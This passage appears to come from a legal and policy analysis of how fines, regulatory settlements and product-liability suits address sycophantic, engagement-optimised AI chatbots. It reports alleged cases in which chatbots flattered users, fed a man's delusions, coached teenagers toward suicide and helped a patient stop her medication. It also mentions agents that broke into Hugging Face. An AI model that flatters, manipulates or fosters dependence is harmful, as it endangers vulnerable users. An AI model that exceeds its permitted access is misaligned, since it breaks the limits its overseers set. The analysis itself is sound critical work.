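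To address conflicts of interest, the attorneys general also wanted companies to separate revenue optimisation from decisions about safety, name executives responsible for sycophantic outputs, and judge staff on safety as well as growth. They wanted companies to teach the people who rate replies about sycophancy, which is a sensible and inexpensive way to improve a reward model.

The letter was a request, although it warned that failing to act might break existing state laws. No company appears to have publicly accepted all 16 demands. Some had already made changes. Character.AI said in autumn 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit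 After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*), but it isn't clear that the letter influenced this.

At least five of the signatories' states have since sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and West Virginia were among eight states that sued on 14 October. Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company by May, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

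### What each sanction changes

A penalty affects an assistant's objective only if it gives the company a reason to change that objective. The available sanctions differ a good deal in how strong a reason they give.

| Sanction | Maximum | What it puts pressure on | Used against an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B, civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | Offering a banned feature | No; the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
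| New York S9051B, disgorgement | All profits from the violation; destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it | Keeping the gains | No |
| Washington HB 2225, private suits | The claimant's losses, with up to $25,000 extra if the court triples them | Practices that cost users money | No; the law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act fines | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation; €15 million or 3% for most other duties | Manipulation, missing notices, poor documentation | Apparently not |
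| DSA fines | 6% of worldwide turnover | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No; ChatGPT's duties have not started |
| Orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Set case by case | Deceptive claims and unfair practices | Yes, over advertising claims |

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of S9051B, does not define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty is hard to predict. It is $25,000 if the feature counts once, which would hardly affect a large company, but a company with a popular assistant could incur billions of dollars in penalties in a day if each flattering reply counts. California's SB 1119 avoids this problem by counting affected children.

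New York's provision for destroying algorithms covers only those trained on unlawfully obtained data. It probably would not apply to a reward model trained on thumbs-up clicks that users gave freely, even if that model had led the assistant to flatter children. The attorney general would do better to seek an injunction, which she can request before a violation occurs. A court could then order the company to stop offering the flattering version.

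Washington lets private individuals sue over breaches of HB 2225 by treating them as breaches of the state's Consumer Protection Act. However, that act compensates only injury to "business or property", and Washington courts have excluded personal injury and emotional distress. A parent could perhaps recover a subscription fee, but not compensation for a child's distress. Private suits may therefore be less effective against chatbots that cause children distress than against those that keep them paying.

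The European fines are large because they rise with a company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the DSA's maximum would be €600 million. But the highest AI Act fine applies to banned practices such as manipulation, and ordinary flattery rarely qualifies. Failing to disclose that an assistant is an AI carries the lower fine, which the operator can avoid by adding a notice without changing the assistant's reward.

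The Commission sometimes gets a company to redesign a product without imposing a fine. In 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and liking posts, because of concerns about addiction. In less than four months, TikTok withdrew the points scheme from the EU and made a binding promise not to bring it back. A similar agreement could commit an assistant's operator to stop training on session length, although the Commission would have to check the training records to know whether the operator had complied.

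In September 2025 the FTC, America's main consumer protection agency, also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they monitor harm. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It has taken action against companies over their claims about assistants. In 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. It has also made companies, including the maker of a photo app in 2021, delete algorithms because they were trained on improperly collected data, but not because of what they optimised for.

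In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because Replika had no effective age checks. The fine concerned who could use the app and how it handled their data. No regulator appears to have fined a company because its assistant flattered people.

### When breaking the rule pays

The chance of enforcement matters as much as the size of the penalty. For example, a hypothetical operator earns $1.2 million a year from a banned feature. If New York's attorney general sued, she could prove 500 violations at $25,000 each, or $12.5 million in total. The expected penalty is that total multiplied by the chance of enforcement.

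| Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Gain from the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $625,000 | $1.2 million | The breach pays by $575,000 |
| 9.6% | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $1.25 million | $1.2 million | The breach loses $50,000 |

Taking away the profits as well makes little difference, raising the total at stake to $13.7 million and lowering the break-even chance of enforcement from 9.6 to about 8.8 per cent. Better evidence matters far more. If the attorney general could prove only 100 violations, the total would fall to $2.5 million and the breach would be profitable unless the chance of enforcement exceeded 48 per cent. Conversation logs and complaints therefore help deter breaches, because they increase both the chance of a case and the number of violations she can prove.

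This calculation suits cases where the operator has a conflict of interest. An operator that earns commission from covert recommendations knows about the feature and what it earns, and can decide to remove it. An operator whose assistant was trained on a misspecified reward often doesn't know that it is breaking the rule, and may be losing customers because of the error, so there is no deliberate breach to deter.

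A penalty might still persuade an honest company to look for faults, but this is less likely if monitoring costs more than the expected penalty. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the company's assistant has a fault like this, a 5 per cent chance of enforcement if it does, and a penalty of $12.5 million. The expected penalty is then $125,000 (0.20 × 0.05 × $12.5 million). If good monitoring costs $200,000 a year and penalties are the company's only concern, it saves money by not looking. A direct duty to monitor would work better here than a higher fine.

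The penalty can also discourage the company from reporting a fault it has found. If it conceals the fault, it faces a 5 per cent chance of paying $12.5 million, or $625,000 on average. If it reports the fault, enforcement is almost certain, so reporting costs less only if the regulator reduces the penalty to less than $1,250 per violation. A regulator could offer that reduction to companies that report and repair an honest mistake quickly, and refuse it to those that profited from the fault.

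These penalties work only if the company can pay them. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 after several lawsuits and serious revenue problems. A company close to insolvency has little to lose from a large fine. S9051B partly addresses this problem by making affiliated companies jointly liable, but only if they purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would stop the state from collecting.

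### Engagement as a design defect

Private lawsuits can address honest mistakes that fines do little to deter. Under strict product liability, even a careful, well-meaning manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective product. Families suing over chatbots argue that an assistant's design includes what its developer optimised it for, so a reward that favours flattery or long conversations can be a design defect.

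California courts use two main tests for defective design. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design. An earlier version of the assistant that flattered users less would be useful evidence that a safer design was feasible.

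The plaintiffs in seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to the lawyers' press release quoted in MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). A later suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports the claims that ChatGPT is designed to maximise engagement and that its safeguards do not sufficiently protect developing minds.

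The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, are also citing OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, against the company. Wan died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. As IBTimes UK explains, the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule but gives less authority to its guidance on regulated medical advice. Her parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard she needed. If this argument succeeds, developers may choose more carefully what to protect, but they may also publish less about how they make those choices.

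The October suits by eight states rely mainly on a different theory, that OpenAI made false claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependence. A company could answer a deception claim by advertising more modestly, but a defective-design claim would require it to change the product. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California's own suit, filed in November, concerns the testing of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face. That suit has little to do with sycophancy.

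### How the companies defend themselves

OpenAI's first defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases is that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a product. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports a similar argument in suits over a shooting at Florida State University. If a court agrees, strict product liability does not apply and the plaintiffs have to prove negligence or breach of another duty. OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. That argument seems better suited to a claim about a particular answer than to one about the training reward that shaped millions of answers.

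Causation may be harder for the plaintiffs to prove. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both points could be true and the design could still be defective, because an assistant might recommend a helpline many times and also agree with a despairing user in between. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died without ChatGPT.

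### What courts have actually decided

| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | What a court has decided | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot drew a 14-year-old into a harmful relationship before his suicide | The design claims could proceed | Settlement announced in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | ChatGPT coached a 16-year-old to kill himself | Nothing on whether the claims are true | Pending, coordinated with other suits |
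| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | ChatGPT fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself | The suit may run alongside one for his mother's estate | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI should have warned the police | Nothing on whether the claims are true | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss 41 suits |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | OpenAI made false safety claims and used sycophancy to build dependence | Nothing yet | Filed in October 2026 |

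The most important ruling came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia* continue. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death, and her ruling does not bind California's courts.

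The parties then reached what the filing called "a mediated settlement in principle", which still needed court approval at the time, according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement may have helped the family, but regulators learned little from it about what Character.AI trained its chatbots to do. A trial might have made this public, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

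*Raine* is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco that began with 12 cases in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* puts the number at 19. The families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI is liable when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a breakdown of eight of the original cases. Five of the eight concern deaths, and three of the five people who died were adults aged 23, 26 and 48, so chatbot laws that protect only minors would not have covered them.

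Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a purely procedural ruling in the Soelberg case. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT's design caused the son's suicide was a different question from whether it caused the mother's death.

Lawsuits over social media are further along. Bloomberg Law's *Social media giants must stand trial* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a Los Angeles judge ruled that juries could decide whether Meta, ByteDance, Alphabet and Snap had designed their platforms to addict young people. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta later settled during jury selection for the second of these trials. Claims over engagement-driven design can therefore reach a jury in California, though a feed that selects other people's posts differs from an assistant that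 writes its own replies.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so calling an assistant a service would not help OpenAI much. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But it does not count information itself as a product, so a company could argue that bad advice is only information. A claimant would do better to challenge the design that kept producing such advice.

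The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include reward weights and release records, although it must protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

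A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control. A substantial modification can also bring an older product under the new rules, so an assistant launched in 2025 could be covered after a major update in 2027.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, and damage to property or data. A user who develops a diagnosed condition after months of flattery could have a claim. The directive would not cover a user who loses money on a business plan the assistant praised, or the sister who never received an apology.

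If an operator's product contains a defective model, both the operator and the model's developer may be liable. If a pupil suffered serious psychological harm, the family could sue the tutoring company without first finding out whether the system prompt or the licensed model's training was at fault. The tutoring company might then recover its costs from the developer. That possibility gives the developer a financial reason to correct a reward that the tutoring company has never seen.
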